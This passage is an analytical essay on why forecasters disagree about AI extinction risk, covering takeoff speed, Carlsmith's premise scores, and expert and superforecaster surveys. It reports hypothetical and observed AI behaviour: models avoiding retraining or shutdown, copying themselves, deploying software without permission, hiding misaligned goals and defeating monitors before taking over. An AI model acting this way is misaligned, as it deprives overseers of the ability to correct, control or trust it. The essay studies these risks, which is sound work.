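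In her answer to Harms, Clara Collier accepted that she had overstated the book's assumption, but she still believed its scenario needs "a pretty radical discontinuity" between the first AGI and the systems before it. She said she would agree with a book arguing that the chance of everyone dying is unacceptably high, but she objected to treating that outcome as certain. Harms replied that the book doesn't establish certainty, and that he would be skeptical of a reader who came away from it as confident as Yudkowsky.

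They continued to disagree about Sable. Collier described the night when Sable realises it can improve itself and escape as a radical break. One reader answered that real models had considered ways to avoid retraining as early as 2024, and that a new generation of models often combines several advances as large as those in the story. The reader conceded that reality would probably be somewhat smoother.

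Another reader thought Collier had some details wrong but was right that Sable's new way of thinking makes it more capable and defeats its monitoring at the same time. This reader pointed out that the two needn't happen together. An update could scramble the AI's reasoning enough to fool the monitors without making it more capable, or the company could relax its safeguards after a test the AI had learned to pass. The escape therefore requires the monitoring to fail unnoticed, which can happen without a jump in ability.

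### MacAskill's objection and the reply

MacAskill argued that the book skips the most important period, when AI goes from roughly human level to strong superintelligence. During that period, people could use a huge amount of AI labour for alignment and learn what the first superintelligent systems will be like. He imagines a process in which humans align an AI slightly below human level, humans and that AI align the next one, and so on. A large jump in capability could skip the middle steps. MacAskill describes Yudkowsky as seeing little value in a gradual approach because the first attempt still has to succeed, and he thinks this view is mistaken.

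Rob Bensinger, who also works with MIRI, wrote the most detailed reply. He doubts that today's trends will continue smoothly to superintelligence, since trends in technology often hold for a few years and then break. But he argues that smooth progress wouldn't help much, comparing a slow takeoff to driving off a 200-foot cliff instead of a 2,000-foot one.

His main example is a general who receives one new soldier a day. The army grows steadily, but one day it becomes large enough for a coup. How the general behaves in tests before that day may be poor evidence of what he will do afterward. Watching his thoughts helps only if the methods that stop him from planning a coup keep working once a coup is possible. Similarly, an AI's options can change abruptly even when its scores rise smoothly.

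MacAskill asked how anyone could be so sure that all the alignment work before that day would be insufficient. That work would include help from near-human AI, and developers might gain extra time by controlling misaligned AIs or making deals with them. Bensinger answered that humans working with AI that is not yet superhuman would make "basically none" of the necessary progress if companies race ahead. He thinks alignment requires a deep understanding of how intelligence works, and that an AI clever enough to supply it would probably also be clever enough to notice that its own goals differ from ours. Without that understanding, in his view, researchers can only patch bad behaviour until they stop seeing warning signs.

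This is the main point on which Bensinger and MacAskill disagree, and it concerns both alignment and how companies will behave. Bensinger expects companies to drop safety promises when they become inconvenient and to use the cheapest fix. Kraus thinks it is hard to rule out AI that is capable enough to produce useful alignment research and well-behaved enough not to kill anyone. Nobody has tried this with AI near the dangerous level, so neither side has direct evidence.

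### Does "only one chance" assume a takeoff?

The claim that humanity gets one chance combines several ideas, and they depend on takeoff to different degrees.

One idea is that some failures are permanent. If an AI takes over the world, nobody can correct the mistake and try again, whether AI took a week or 20 years to reach that point.

Another is that there will be a particular system, or group of systems, that could cause the permanent failure. A reader commenting on Harms's essay rejected this, comparing AI to a technology for genetically enhancing humans that gets a little better every year. Enhanced people would gradually take over companies and governments, but developers would never have to get one "superhuman" right the first time, because they could fix problems in each generation before the next. A defender replied that the argument concerns the first AI that humans couldn't contain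 if it were misaligned, however intelligent it is. Someone can deny that such an AI will ever exist, perhaps because other AIs and institutions will keep it in check.

This part depends somewhat on takeoff speed. A single company is more likely to build an AI that nobody can contain if it gets far ahead of its rivals, which is easier when progress is fast. But many AI systems could also take control together after years of gradual progress, as in Christiano's scenarios. Another reader argued that the point of no return might pass long before anybody notices a takeover. After that point, people would no longer have the power to fix each new generation of AI.

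Near certainty of catastrophe depends most on the claim that what developers learn before the critical point won't be enough. Kraus questions the sharp line Yudkowsky and Soares draw between AI weak enough to study safely and AI strong enough to end the world. He suspects they expect a threshold like the one between chimpanzees and humans, after which ability rises steeply. He thinks a step-by-step approach could keep working if there is no such threshold.

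Suppose AI improves gradually, going through 20 generations before one could take over the world, and each new generation has an independent 1% chance of breaking the alignment methods without anyone noticing. The chance that the methods fail at some point is then 18%. For failure to be 95% likely, the chance at each step would have to be about 14%. If a single large jump replaced the 20 steps, a pessimist could reach 95% by assuming a 95% chance of failure at that jump alone.

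Yudkowsky and Soares can also reach near certainty by arguing that alignment methods never worked. If developers have only been hiding the symptoms of bad goals since the first generation, it hardly matters how many steps AI takes to become powerful, because it behaves well while it is weak and stops when it no longer has to. This argument depends on how difficult alignment is and doesn't require a sudden jump in ability.

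So Collier was right that the single chance doesn't by itself justify near certainty, but the additional reason needn't be a jump. Yudkowsky and Soares rely mostly on the belief that alignment is far too hard for the time and methods available. They may also expect a jump, but they don't need one. Their estimate therefore depends much less on takeoff than Collier first suggested, and much more on whether today's alignment methods change an AI's goals or only its behaviour.

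Time still matters to them, however. Harms says that Yudkowsky and Soares both think a wiser and better-informed civilisation could build an aligned superintelligence and should. In their view, even a slow takeoff leaves far too little time. Bensinger compares it to giving alchemists ten years instead of one to turn lead into gold, and MacAskill understands the book's proposal as a delay of decades. If alignment takes 50 years, neither a six-month takeoff nor a six-year one is long enough to solve it.

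| Author | Estimate and event | Horizon and conditions | View of takeoff | View of alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky and Soares | Near certainty that everyone dies | No date; somebody builds superintelligence with methods like today's | Explosion plausible but not necessary | Far beyond current knowledge; weaker AI can't do the work |
| Yudkowsky | 99.5% that AI kills Kevin Roose | No date; a remark to Roose | As above | As above |
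| Kokotajlo | 70% that things go horribly wrong | No date | Median of 2030 for AI at the level of top experts; *AI 2027* has superintelligence within months | Probably solvable in a careful decade, but not in three months |
| Kokotajlo | 15% for total catastrophe | US and China agree to take about a decade | Governments slow it deliberately | As above |
| Lifland | Under 50% that all humans die | A misaligned AI has already taken control | Median of two years from automated coder to superintelligence | Very unsure |
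| Byrnes | Above 50% for extinction, by implication | No date | Zero to two years once a new kind of AI shows clear promise | Much harder for that kind of AI than for language models |
| Shlegeris | About 1–40% for an AI takeover, by MacAskill's description | No date | Similar to the AI Futures Model | Near certainty of failure is unjustified |
| Shulman | 20%, as a blogger reports it; event unclear | No date | Larger explosion than MacAskill expects | Many partial measures can help |
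| MacAskill | 1–10% for existential risk from AI | No date | Three to five years' progress in the first year after AI automates AI research | Each generation of AI can help align the next |

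## The same premises scored by people with different takeoff views

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) broke the case for catastrophe into six premises. Open Philanthropy, where Carlsmith worked, then asked reviewers to give each premise a probability. About a dozen people scored the same argument for the same event and date, so their estimates are easier to compare than estimates of different events by different dates. Fast takeoff is not one of the premises, so the scores show where people disagree when they aren't asked about takeoff directly.

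### Carlsmith's six premises

The event is an existential catastrophe by 2070 that happens because AI systems seek power in ways nobody intended. Carlsmith has a particular kind of AI in mind. It outperforms the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as scientific research or military strategy. It also makes plans to reach its objectives, and it understands the world well enough to see what it could do with more power. Each premise assumes that the ones before it are true:

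- *Timelines:* By 2070, it will be possible and affordable to build such AI (65%).
- *Incentives:* There will be strong incentives to build it (80%).
- *Alignment difficulty:* Building such AI so that it doesn't seek power in unintended ways will be much harder than building a version that does but still looks attractive to use (40%).
- *High-impact failures:* Some systems that people deploy will seek power in unintended ways and together cause more than $1 trillion of damage (65%).
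- *Disempowerment:* The problem will grow until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power (40%).
- *Catastrophe:* This loss of power will be an existential catastrophe (95%).

The product is just over 5%. Carlsmith's central estimate moved between about 1% and 10% depending on his mood, and the highest scores he found reasonable gave about 40%. The 5% accounts for the chance that nobody can build such AI by 2070. If somebody can, his scores imply a risk of about 8%.

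He thought a fast takeoff, an intelligence explosion or one group's large lead could each make a difference, but that serious risks could arise without them, so he assumed none of them. The 5% estimate therefore covers both fast and slow takeoffs.

In May 2022, Carlsmith added a note that his estimate had risen above 10%, but he gave no new scores for the premises. In discussions with reviewers, he had suggested that an AI able to do a trillion dollars of damage might be close to able to take over, so his disempowerment score might be too low. He had also suggested, in the comments on *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, that multiplying so many premises might have biased the result downward. To reach 10% by changing only the disempowerment score, he would have had to raise it from 40% to about 78%.

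### The reviewers' scores

Most of the reviews date from 2021. The table shows the scores, in percent, that Carlsmith and eight reviewers gave, along with their views on takeoff or on how well people would correct failures. Each total is the product of that person's six scores.

| | Timelines | Incentives | Alignment difficulty | High-impact failures | Disempowerment | Catastrophe | Total | View on takeoff or correction |
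|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soares | 85 | 100 | 90 | 95 | 95 | 100 | 69 | Expects abilities to jump as AI thinks better |
| Kokotajlo | 77 | 90 | 75 | 90 | 95 | 98 | 44 | Sees many ways for useful warnings not to come |
| Lifland | 65 | 90 | 75 | 90 | 80 | 95 | 30 | Thinks few AIs could cause a huge disaster but not take over |
| Levinstein | 75 | 65 | 65 | 80 | 50 | 90 | 11 | Wants more attention to the balance between aligned and misaligned AI |
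| Nanda | 65 | 50 | 70 | 63 | 64 | 98 | 9 | Wants warnings to have a premise of their own |
| Carlsmith | 65 | 80 | 40 | 65 | 40 | 95 | 5 | Thinks correction is more likely if takeoff is slow |
| Tarsney | 55 | 80 | 50 | 40 | 50 | 80 | 3.5 | Somewhat more hopeful than Carlsmith about avoiding large failures |
| Aschenbrenner | 25 | 80 | 40 | 65 | 20 | 50 | 0.5 | Thinks people can correct failures unless takeoff is sudden or many AIs deceive them for years |
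| Garfinkel | 30 | 80 | 15 | 50 | 30 | 75 | 0.4 | If progress is gradual, expects people to notice problems early |

Soares (2021), in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, also scored a version with three premises and got 77%, the figure usually given in lists of estimates. Kokotajlo's overall estimate was 65%, well above the product of his scores for the individual premises. The philosopher David Thorstad's total was the lowest in the table, at 0.00002%. He gave alignment difficulty only 0.1% and disempowerment 0.5%.

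Two reviewers outside the table, the philosopher David Wallace and an anonymous software engineer, both ended up at about 2%, but for different reasons. Wallace thought such AI was only 10% likely to be possible by 2070 and gave alignment difficulty 30%, but he gave high-impact failures 95% if the earlier premises held. The engineer gave timelines 90% and alignment difficulty 80%, but high-impact failures only 10%, because they expected people to learn from warnings and fix the problems. Evidence that alignment is hard would change Wallace's estimate much more than the engineer's, since the engineer already thought this likely.

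### Which premises produce the spread

Soares's total is about 133 times Aschenbrenner's, and that ratio is the product of six smaller ratios, one for each premise. For example, their disempowerment scores of 95% and 20% contribute a factor of 4.75. Taking the logarithm of each ratio shows what share of the gap comes from each premise.

Each of the first three columns below does this for the gap between Soares and one other person. The last column divides the spread among all nine people in the previous table. Each figure in that column is the covariance between the log of a premise's score and the log of the total, divided by the variance of the log of the total. All figures are percentages, and rounding makes some columns add up to 99 or 101.

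| Premise | Soares and Carlsmith | Soares and Aschenbrenner | Soares and Garfinkel | All nine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timelines | 10 | 25 | 20 | 22 |
| Incentives | 9 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| Alignment difficulty | 31 | 17 | 35 | 26 |
| High-impact failures | 15 | 8 | 12 | 12 |
| Disempowerment | 33 | 32 | 22 | 28 |
| Catastrophe | 2 | 14 | 6 | 10 |

Alignment difficulty and disempowerment each account for slightly more than a quarter of the spread among the nine. High-impact failures and disempowerment, the two premises about whether people stop failures before they become permanent, together account for about two fifths. The sample is small and Open Philanthropy chose the reviewers, so these shares are weak evidence about AI researchers in general.

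Timelines account for another fifth of the gap, but that disagreement is now largely out of date. Scores of 25% or 30% for 2070 look far too low after the AI progress since 2021. If we set timelines to 100% for everyone, Soares's total rises to 81%, Carlsmith's to 8% and Aschenbrenner's to 2%. Soares's total is then about 39 times Aschenbrenner's. Disempowerment accounts for 43% of their remaining gap on the log scale, and alignment difficulty for 22%.

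Garfinkel's low total comes more from his views on alignment. In his answers to the *Alignment report reviewer questions*, he says the least convincing part of the report is the claim that AI systems with almost any flawed objective would have reason to seek power. He also thinks a future AI "system" may be a large collection of separate programs, more like a company than a person. If a tendency to seek power came only from how the programs interact, he would be more optimistic, partly because keeping people involved at certain points would be a more promising safeguard.

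A later group was much less worried about disempowerment than about alignment. In 2023, the forecasting company Good Judgment collected scores from 21 superforecasters, people with strong records of predicting world events. In *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Carlsmith reported that they scored the first three premises higher than he had, including 58% for alignment difficulty. But they gave 25% to high-impact failures, 5% to disempowerment and 40% to catastrophe, and their overall estimate was 1%. We can't tell from the scores whether they expected a slow takeoff or trusted people to regain control.

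### Where takeoff enters the scores

Takeoff speed matters most clearly for the disempowerment premise. Carlsmith writes that a trillion dollars of damage is still very far from humanity losing all power, especially if takeoff is slow. After a serious incident, companies might recall products, legislators might pass laws, and governments might agree to ban some systems. A fast takeoff leaves less time for any of this, so a reviewer who expects one should give disempowerment a higher score, even though the premise doesn't mention speed.

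Soares thinks that few AI systems will be strong enough to cause a trillion-dollar disaster but too weak to kill everyone. He suggests this may be because he expects faster gains in ability than Carlsmith does. In his analogy, a million hours of work by six-year-olds may be useless for a task that 14-year-olds could do in the same time. Developers might spend years getting AI from the level of a rat to that of a monkey in some field, then pass the important threshold in a weekend.

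Carlsmith also imagined a disaster in which a rogue AI killed 50 million people before the world stopped it by turning off the internet and destroying large numbers of computers. He expected research bans and even threats to bomb large computing clusters afterwards. Soares agreed that such a disaster might change people's minds, but thought it very unlikely that an AI would do that much damage and then be stopped. At least in this case, they disagreed more about how quickly AI would pass through the capability levels at which governments could react than about how governments would react.

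Takeoff also affects the scores for alignment difficulty. Soares expected alignment to be too hard to solve between the time when one team builds sufficiently capable AI and the time when somebody deploys it, though not harder than every other technical problem people have faced. Carlsmith expected researchers to have years to work with systems advanced enough to reveal the real problem, while their research and AI tools improved. Some of the difference between Soares's 90% and Carlsmith's 40% is therefore a disagreement about how much time researchers will have, rather than about the technical problem itself.

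But Soares doesn't think a somewhat slower takeoff would help much. When Carlsmith asked about AI speeding up AI research, Soares answered, in Rob Bensinger's summary, that this might determine whether the final stretch lasts three months or three years, but that it would affect humanity's chances much less than how well prepared people were when the stretch began. His a − b in the gap formula is therefore small. He would give much better odds if human-level AI came after 2070, because people would have decades to prepare.

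### Aschenbrenner's two conditions

Leopold Aschenbrenner thought takeoff made a much bigger difference. In *Alignment report reviewer questions*, which gives his views as of July 2021, he wrote that AI doom scenarios depend on one of two quite specific premises, either that many AI systems deceive people in a correlated way for years or that there is "foom" (sudden, explosive self-improvement). He put the risk of an existential catastrophe by 2070 at about 0.5%, or about 1.3% with Carlsmith's timelines.

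He argued that without a fast takeoff, a misaligned AI would appear in a world full of other advanced AI. Competition would restrain it, much as it does China and Amazon. People could use narrower AI systems to defend their computers and do alignment research. Governments could intercept chip shipments or bomb data centres. He also thought society was generally too cautious about new technology. For example, no country ran trials in 2020 that deliberately infected volunteers to speed up COVID vaccines.

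Correlated deception would get around these defences, but he found it implausible. Many systems would have to behave well through testing and years of use, and rival countries would have to put similar systems in charge of their armed forces. He thought that if people did let AI take over, it would probably be because its values were only slightly wrong, and he had already excluded most such cases from his disempowerment score. He gave catastrophe only 50% mainly because he found it plausible that AI would have better values than people.

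Carlsmith answered with a comparison to chimpanzees, which have lost control of their future even though humans compete with each other and no single human rules the world. Similarly, powerful AI systems could each try to maximize clicks on a different website. They might keep each other in check and still leave humans no power. They could also all be misaligned without coordinating, because if nobody knows how to align such systems, everyone who builds one will build a misaligned one.

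This route to catastrophe requires neither foom nor coordinated deception, so Aschenbrenner's list is incomplete. It does require humans to fall behind even with help from other AI, which Aschenbrenner thought unlikely. Carlsmith expected that help to be a temporary fix at best unless somebody also solved alignment.

If Aschenbrenner had become certain of foom and raised his scores for disempowerment and catastrophe to 95% each, his total would have risen about ninefold, from 0.5% to 4.7%. That would close 45% of the gap with Soares on a logarithmic scale, but only 6% in percentage points. Most of the remaining difference comes from his scores for timelines and alignment difficulty. He might have changed those too, but even someone who names foom as one of two routes to doom can have other reasons for a very low estimate.

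### Whether multiplying premises gives too low an answer

Soares also objected more generally to Carlsmith's method. He argued that people who want to look reasonably uncertain tend to give each step a probability near one half. Multiplying six such probabilities gives about 1.5%, and multiplying three gives 12.5%, whatever the argument is about. Carlsmith's 5% lies between the two. Yudkowsky calls this the "multiple-stage fallacy".

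The mistake is easy to make when an unstated factor affects several premises. In his reply to Soares, Carlsmith named a fast or concentrated takeoff as one factor that might do this. Suppose a fast takeoff has a 50% chance, and that alignment difficulty, high-impact failures and disempowerment are each 90% likely if it happens and 30% likely if it doesn't. Someone who averages over the two cases will give each premise 60%, for a product of about 22%, but the correct answer is about 38%. Once alignment has turned out to be difficult, a fast takeoff is more likely, so the second premise should get 75% and, if that also holds, the third should get 84%. People who forget to raise the later scores will underestimate the risk.

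The bias can be real, but the reviewers' answers suggest that its size varies a lot. Soares got 69% with six premises and 77% with three. On a logarithmic scale, that difference is only about 4% of his gap with Carlsmith, though he was deliberately trying to avoid the bias. Kokotajlo raised his estimate from 44% to 65%, partly because of this bias. In the comments on *Reviews of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Garfinkel wrote that he was surprised that his scores implied only 0.4%. He would have predicted something closer to "a couple percent", and he thought the number of premises might have biased the result downward.

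Using 65% for Kokotajlo and 2% for Garfinkel shrinks the ratio between their estimates from about 108 to about 33. This correction removes roughly a quarter of the gap on a logarithmic scale, which is a lot, but a large disagreement remains.

The superforecasters' median scores multiply to 0.2%, but their overall estimate was 1%, a similar discrepancy. This is weaker evidence for the fallacy because the median of several people's products need not equal the product of their median scores, even if every person reasons perfectly.

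Carlsmith's main defence was that some arguments depend on several things being true. His example was being struck by lightning while a shark is eating you, just after you have won the lottery, which nobody should treat as a single claim with an even chance. He thought even the shortest case for AI catastrophe had to include at least three claims: that the AI will exist, that aligning it is hard, and that people will fail. He accepted that catastrophe could happen without some of his premises, for instance if somebody deployed a dangerous system by accident, but he didn't think such cases made up more than half of the risk.

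A long list of premises doesn't have to produce a tiny probability. *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's why* worked through 11 claims and initially calculated a probability of 37.5%. Giving each claim a 50% chance and multiplying them would have produced 0.05%. The author thought 37.5% was far too high and used other considerations to lower it to 3.38%, then raised the estimate a year later.

Soares suggested also listing everything that has to go right. In his example, humanity survives to 2070 only if it has at least 20 years to prepare, alignment is fairly easy, and researchers take the problem seriously and are good at it. Someone who gives these 50%, 75% and 60% gets a 22.5% chance of survival. Carlsmith replied that humanity might survive without all three, so this list can make survival look too unlikely. Making both lists is still useful because it can reveal mistakes. If someone gets a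 5% chance of doom from one list and a 22.5% chance of survival from the other, at least one of the estimates must be wrong.

The philosophers Herman Cappelen, Simon Goldstein and John Hawthorne use only two premises in *AI Survival Stories* (2025): AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. The first premise is false if scientific barriers stop AI from becoming that powerful or if people ban the research. The second is false if the AI's goals keep it from destroying humanity or if people can reliably detect and disable dangerous systems. Humanity is destroyed only if all four of these ways to survive fail, so a reader still has to estimate four probabilities and multiply them. If each has a 50% chance of failing, given that the earlier ones have failed, the chance of destruction is about 6%. If each has a 90% chance of failing, it is about 66%.

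Neither premise mentions takeoff, but takeoff speed affects the same kinds of judgement as in Carlsmith's argument. A ban takes time to negotiate, and people need time to find and disable dangerous systems. Suppose a fast takeoff raises the chance of failure from 50% to 90% for those two steps and leaves the other two at 50%. The chance that all four fail then rises from about 6% to about 20%. A fast takeoff can add much less, in proportion, for a pessimist who already puts all four at 90%. Even if it made a ban and detection certain to fail, the total would rise only from 66% to 81%.

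## What surveys and forecasting studies show about the source of the gap

The last few sections covered only a few authors, most of them well known partly because their views are striking. Surveys and forecasting studies include more people, and some have questions about an intelligence explosion as well as about catastrophe. None of those covered here directly measures how much of the gap comes from assumptions about takeoff, but one comes fairly close.

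### The 2023 survey of AI researchers

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports an October 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published at six leading AI venues. About 15% of the people contacted took part. GPT-4 was only months old at the time, so the survey doesn't measure what researchers think now.

Respondents to one question estimated the probability that future AI advances would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity. The question had no end date and didn't assume that anyone would build advanced AI. The median of the 1,321 answers was 5%, but a minority of very high answers raised the mean to 16.2%.

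Other randomly chosen respondents got slightly different questions. When the question covered only the next 100 years, the median was again 5%. When it covered only catastrophes caused by people's inability to control AI, the median was 10%. That is odd, because these catastrophes are a subset of those caused by AI advances, so they can't be more likely. Naming a cause may have made the catastrophe easier to imagine. A difference of a few points between two surveys could therefore come from wording alone.

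The questions about an explosion concerned what would happen after machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, without help. About 300 people answered each one:

| Question | Median answer |
|---|---|
| Is it broadly correct that AI doing nearly all research could make technological progress over ten times faster within five years? | 41–60% likely |
| Will technological progress be explosive two years after machines reach this level? | 20% |
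| Will it be explosive 30 years after? | 80% |
| Will AI be vastly better than humans at all tasks two years after? | 10% |
| Will it be vastly better 30 years after? | 60% |

The 10% is the closest of these figures to a probability of fast takeoff, though two years is longer than a fast takeoff. Someone who gave 10% here and 5% for extinction or disempowerment could believe that all the risk comes from a fast takeoff, which would then have a 50% chance of leading to one of those outcomes. They could also believe that takeoff speed doesn't affect the risk.

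To find out which view is more common, we would need to know whether the people who expected an intelligence explosion also gave higher probabilities of catastrophe. Grace and colleagues report the two sets of answers separately. The comparison should be possible, since nearly everyone in the survey answered some question about extremely bad outcomes. With 300 people, even a fairly weak correlation of 0.15 would probably be statistically significant.

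Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the year by which researchers gave machines a 50% chance of outperforming humans at every task moved from 2060 to 2047, but their median answers about an intelligence explosion and about extinction stayed almost the same. As a group, researchers came to expect powerful AI much sooner without expecting a faster takeoff or more danger.

There is also some evidence that people can give a low estimate of catastrophe without thinking that alignment is easy. Some respondents read a short version of the computer scientist Stuart Russell's argument that a powerful AI might carry out its instructions literally even when the result isn't what people meant. About 57% said this problem was harder than other problems in AI, although a problem can be harder than most and still be solvable.

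### Bringing pessimists and sceptics together

The Forecasting Research Institute tried to find out more directly what divides the two sides. In its 2022 tournament, the median AI expert had given a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster had given 0.38%. Neither group persuaded the other much.

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues) describes a follow-up in April and May 2023 with 22 people. The 11 sceptics were nine superforecasters and two experts who had all put the probability of extinction below 1% in the tournament. The 11 "concerned" participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject well, and the organisers expected them to give more than 10%. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the study, recommended some of the concerned participants. Because the organisers chose the two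 groups to disagree, the size of the gap between them doesn't show how far apart experts in general are.

Participants estimated the probability of an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as extinction or a collapse that left fewer than a million people, or a tiny world economy, for at least a million years. An AI takeover that left most people alive and prosperous wouldn't count. At the start, the median estimate was 0.1% among sceptics and 25% among concerned participants. After eight weeks of reading, written debate and video calls, the medians were 0.12% and 20%. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, but three of them attributed the change to growing attention to AI risk among politicians and the public rather than to the sceptics' arguments.

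The two sides could summarise each other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain much of the gap. The organisers therefore looked for "cruxes", questions whose answers would change people's estimates. They and the participants came up with about 250 ideas and turned the most promising into forecasting questions, nearly all of which would have an answer by 2030. Participants spent about ten minutes on each of 33 questions and about an hour on each of four more detailed ones. For every question, they estimated how likely the event was and how likely an existential catastrophe would be if it happened. The organisers then calculated the risk if it didn't happen.

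They scored each question in two ways. One score measured how much a person could expect to learn from the answer, based on how much each possible answer would change their estimate and how likely that answer was. The other measured how much closer two people could expect their estimates to be once they knew the answer.

The best question on the second score was whether an organisation such as METR, which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, would find by the end of 2030 that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. A sceptic whom the report calls Blake put the risk of catastrophe at 0.2%, while another participant, Yael, put it at 22.9%. If testers found these abilities, Yael's estimate would rise to 30.5% and Blake's would barely move, so they would disagree more. If testers didn't find them, Yael's would fall to 19.4%. Both participants thought this was the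 more likely result, so they could expect their gap to shrink, but only by about 5%.

That was the typical result for the best question in the study. Answering that question would bring people's views closer mainly because the concerned group would worry less if nothing alarming happened by 2030.

### The questions about takeoff

Three of the questions were about AI speeding up AI research or the economy. The table shows the median answers, with the concerned group first and the sceptics second. In the last column, I used Kitagawa's method on those medians to estimate how much of the gap comes from the groups' different expectations about the event. The estimate is rough because the medians in a row may come from different people.

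| Event | Chance that it happens | Risk if it happens | Risk if it doesn't | Share of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By 2030, an AI writes software that is better at writing AI software, and deploys it, without anyone asking or permitting it to | 10% and 2% | 30% and 0.21% | 21% and 0.1% | 2% |
| By 2030, the computing power needed for a leading result in a major area of AI falls 100-fold within a month | 15% and 2% | 32% and 0.3% | 23% and 0.1% | 2% |
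| By 2070, the world economy grows by more than 15% in a year | 43% and 2% | 26% and 0.5% | 20% and 0.1% | 6% |

The groups disagreed a lot about how likely these events were, but almost all of the gap between their estimates of catastrophe comes from disagreement about how dangerous AI would be whether or not they happened. Even if both groups learned that AI had rewritten itself without permission, the concerned group's estimate would still be about 140 times the sceptics'.

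The first question also mixes takeoff with alignment. An AI that deploys its own software without permission isn't doing what its developers intended, so some of the rise from 21% to 30% probably reflects evidence of misalignment. The second question separates the two better. According to Rosenberg and colleagues, both groups tended to see such a sudden gain in efficiency as a sign that AI could improve itself, and nearly everyone thought it would be bad news.

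If explosive economic growth occurred, ten participants would raise their estimate of catastrophe, eight would lower it and four wouldn't change it. Some thought such growth would show that people could control very powerful AI, because otherwise they wouldn't be getting rich from it. Others thought AI that useful would soon become dangerous. For the concerned group, this question was more informative than any that would be answered by 2030, but learning the answer would be expected to widen the gap between the two groups' estimates.

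These results count against the idea that the gap comes mainly from different expectations about takeoff in the next few years. They don't rule out a larger effect from disagreement about later takeoffs. Someone might give an explosion only a 10% chance by 2030 but a 70% chance by 2045, and the first two questions would not capture most of that increase.

### Decades or centuries

The answers to the longer-term questions suggest that takeoff does matter. Both groups expected AI to outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant kinds of mental work by 2100, with median probabilities of 88% for the concerned group and 90% for the sceptics. But the median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, while the median sceptic expected this in 2450. Three sceptics said it would never happen.

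The sceptics gave several reasons for such a long delay. The last few per cent of tasks might be the hardest to automate, as with self-driving cars. Robots might improve much more slowly than software, and AI might run out of useful training data. People might decide not to use powerful AI widely, or find it too expensive. The median sceptic gave about a 20% chance that by 2100 people would have developed powerful AI without deploying it widely, compared with 4% for the concerned group.

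The debate about fast and slow takeoffs is usually about months versus years, but many of these sceptics were thinking of centuries, so even a slow takeoff this century would be surprisingly quick to them. In the formula from earlier, their b mostly covers futures in which AI doesn't get far beyond human ability before 2100. Evidence that takeoff would last five years instead of five months would lower a pessimist's estimate, but it might raise a sceptic's.

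Rosenberg and colleagues list the time until AI far exceeds humans as one of four main sources of disagreement. The others are how often AI would develop goals that lead to human extinction, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. Participants didn't estimate the risk of catastrophe separately for different lengths of takeoff, so we can't calculate how much of the disagreement comes from their different views on timing.

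One concerned participant did connect takeoff directly to the risk. When asked for the sceptics' best arguments, this participant said that if progress is smooth, a dangerous AI would exist alongside many others that are nearly as capable and have reasons to stop it. Leopold Aschenbrenner made a similar argument when he scored Carlsmith's premises.

Changing the event or the time horizon narrows the gap far more than any of the cruxes. The organisers also asked about a broader set of bad outcomes from AI, which included the loss of half the world's population and a severe fall in human well-being:

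| Event and horizon | Concerned group | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe by 2100 | 20% | 0.12% |
| Any of the broader set of bad outcomes by 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| Any of the broader set over the next 1,000 years | 40% | 30% |

Broadening the event reduces the ratio of the concerned group's estimate to the sceptics' from about 170 to less than five, and the longer horizon then reduces it to about 1.3. The gap in percentage points, however, first grows from 20 to 27, then falls to 10. The sceptics were quite worried about AI, but they mostly expected the damage to come after 2100 and to leave survivors.

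The groups also differed in what they counted as evidence. The sceptics distrusted long theoretical arguments and started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from what has often happened to other species when a more intelligent one arrived. For each group, the most informative question that would be answered by 2030 was whether people it already trusted would change their minds. The median sceptic wouldn't change their estimate at all if several leading alignment researchers halved theirs.

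The study had only 22 participants, and few of the questions reliably scored better than the others. Some answers were also unstable. When the concerned group spent ten minutes on a question about increasingly deadly AI accidents, the accidents seemed to be a reason for more worry, but when they spent an hour on it, the median participant treated them as a reason for less.

### Familiarity and self-selection

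Some experts may give low estimates because they haven't considered the arguments for high ones, but this probably doesn't explain every low estimate. Severin Field's survey, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), found that many AI experts are highly skilled in machine learning but have had little exposure to the main ideas in AI safety. The sceptics in the Forecasting Research Institute's study, however, spent a median of 80 hours on the project and could explain the arguments for a high estimate, and their median estimate rose by only 0.02 percentage points.

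In the 2023 survey, researchers who had thought a lot about the effects of smarter-than-human machines gave a median of 9% for extinction or disempowerment, compared with 5% for those who had thought little about them. Grace and colleagues warn that thinking about the subject might make people worried, but worried people might also choose to think about it more. They also report a much larger difference, in which 71% of the first group and 34% of the second gave extremely bad outcomes more than a 10% chance. This is hard to reconcile with another of their tables, which puts the median for such outcomes at 5% in both groups, so the difference between 9% and 5% seems safer to use.

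An average can be much higher when people choose to take part. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) surveyed people who came to hear Nate Soares talk about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* at Harvard in March 2026. The 89 who answered both before and after the event gave a mean probability of 50.5% beforehand and 56.9% afterwards that AI would cause extinction or similarly severe disempowerment. The AI researchers' mean on a similar question in 2023 was 16.2%.

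The audience was therefore 34 points above the researchers before Soares spoke, and the event added about 6. Self-selection can't explain all of the 34 points. Unlike the researchers, the Harvard audience was asked to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded, and chose from ranges instead of giving a number. AI had also advanced a great deal since the researchers were surveyed.

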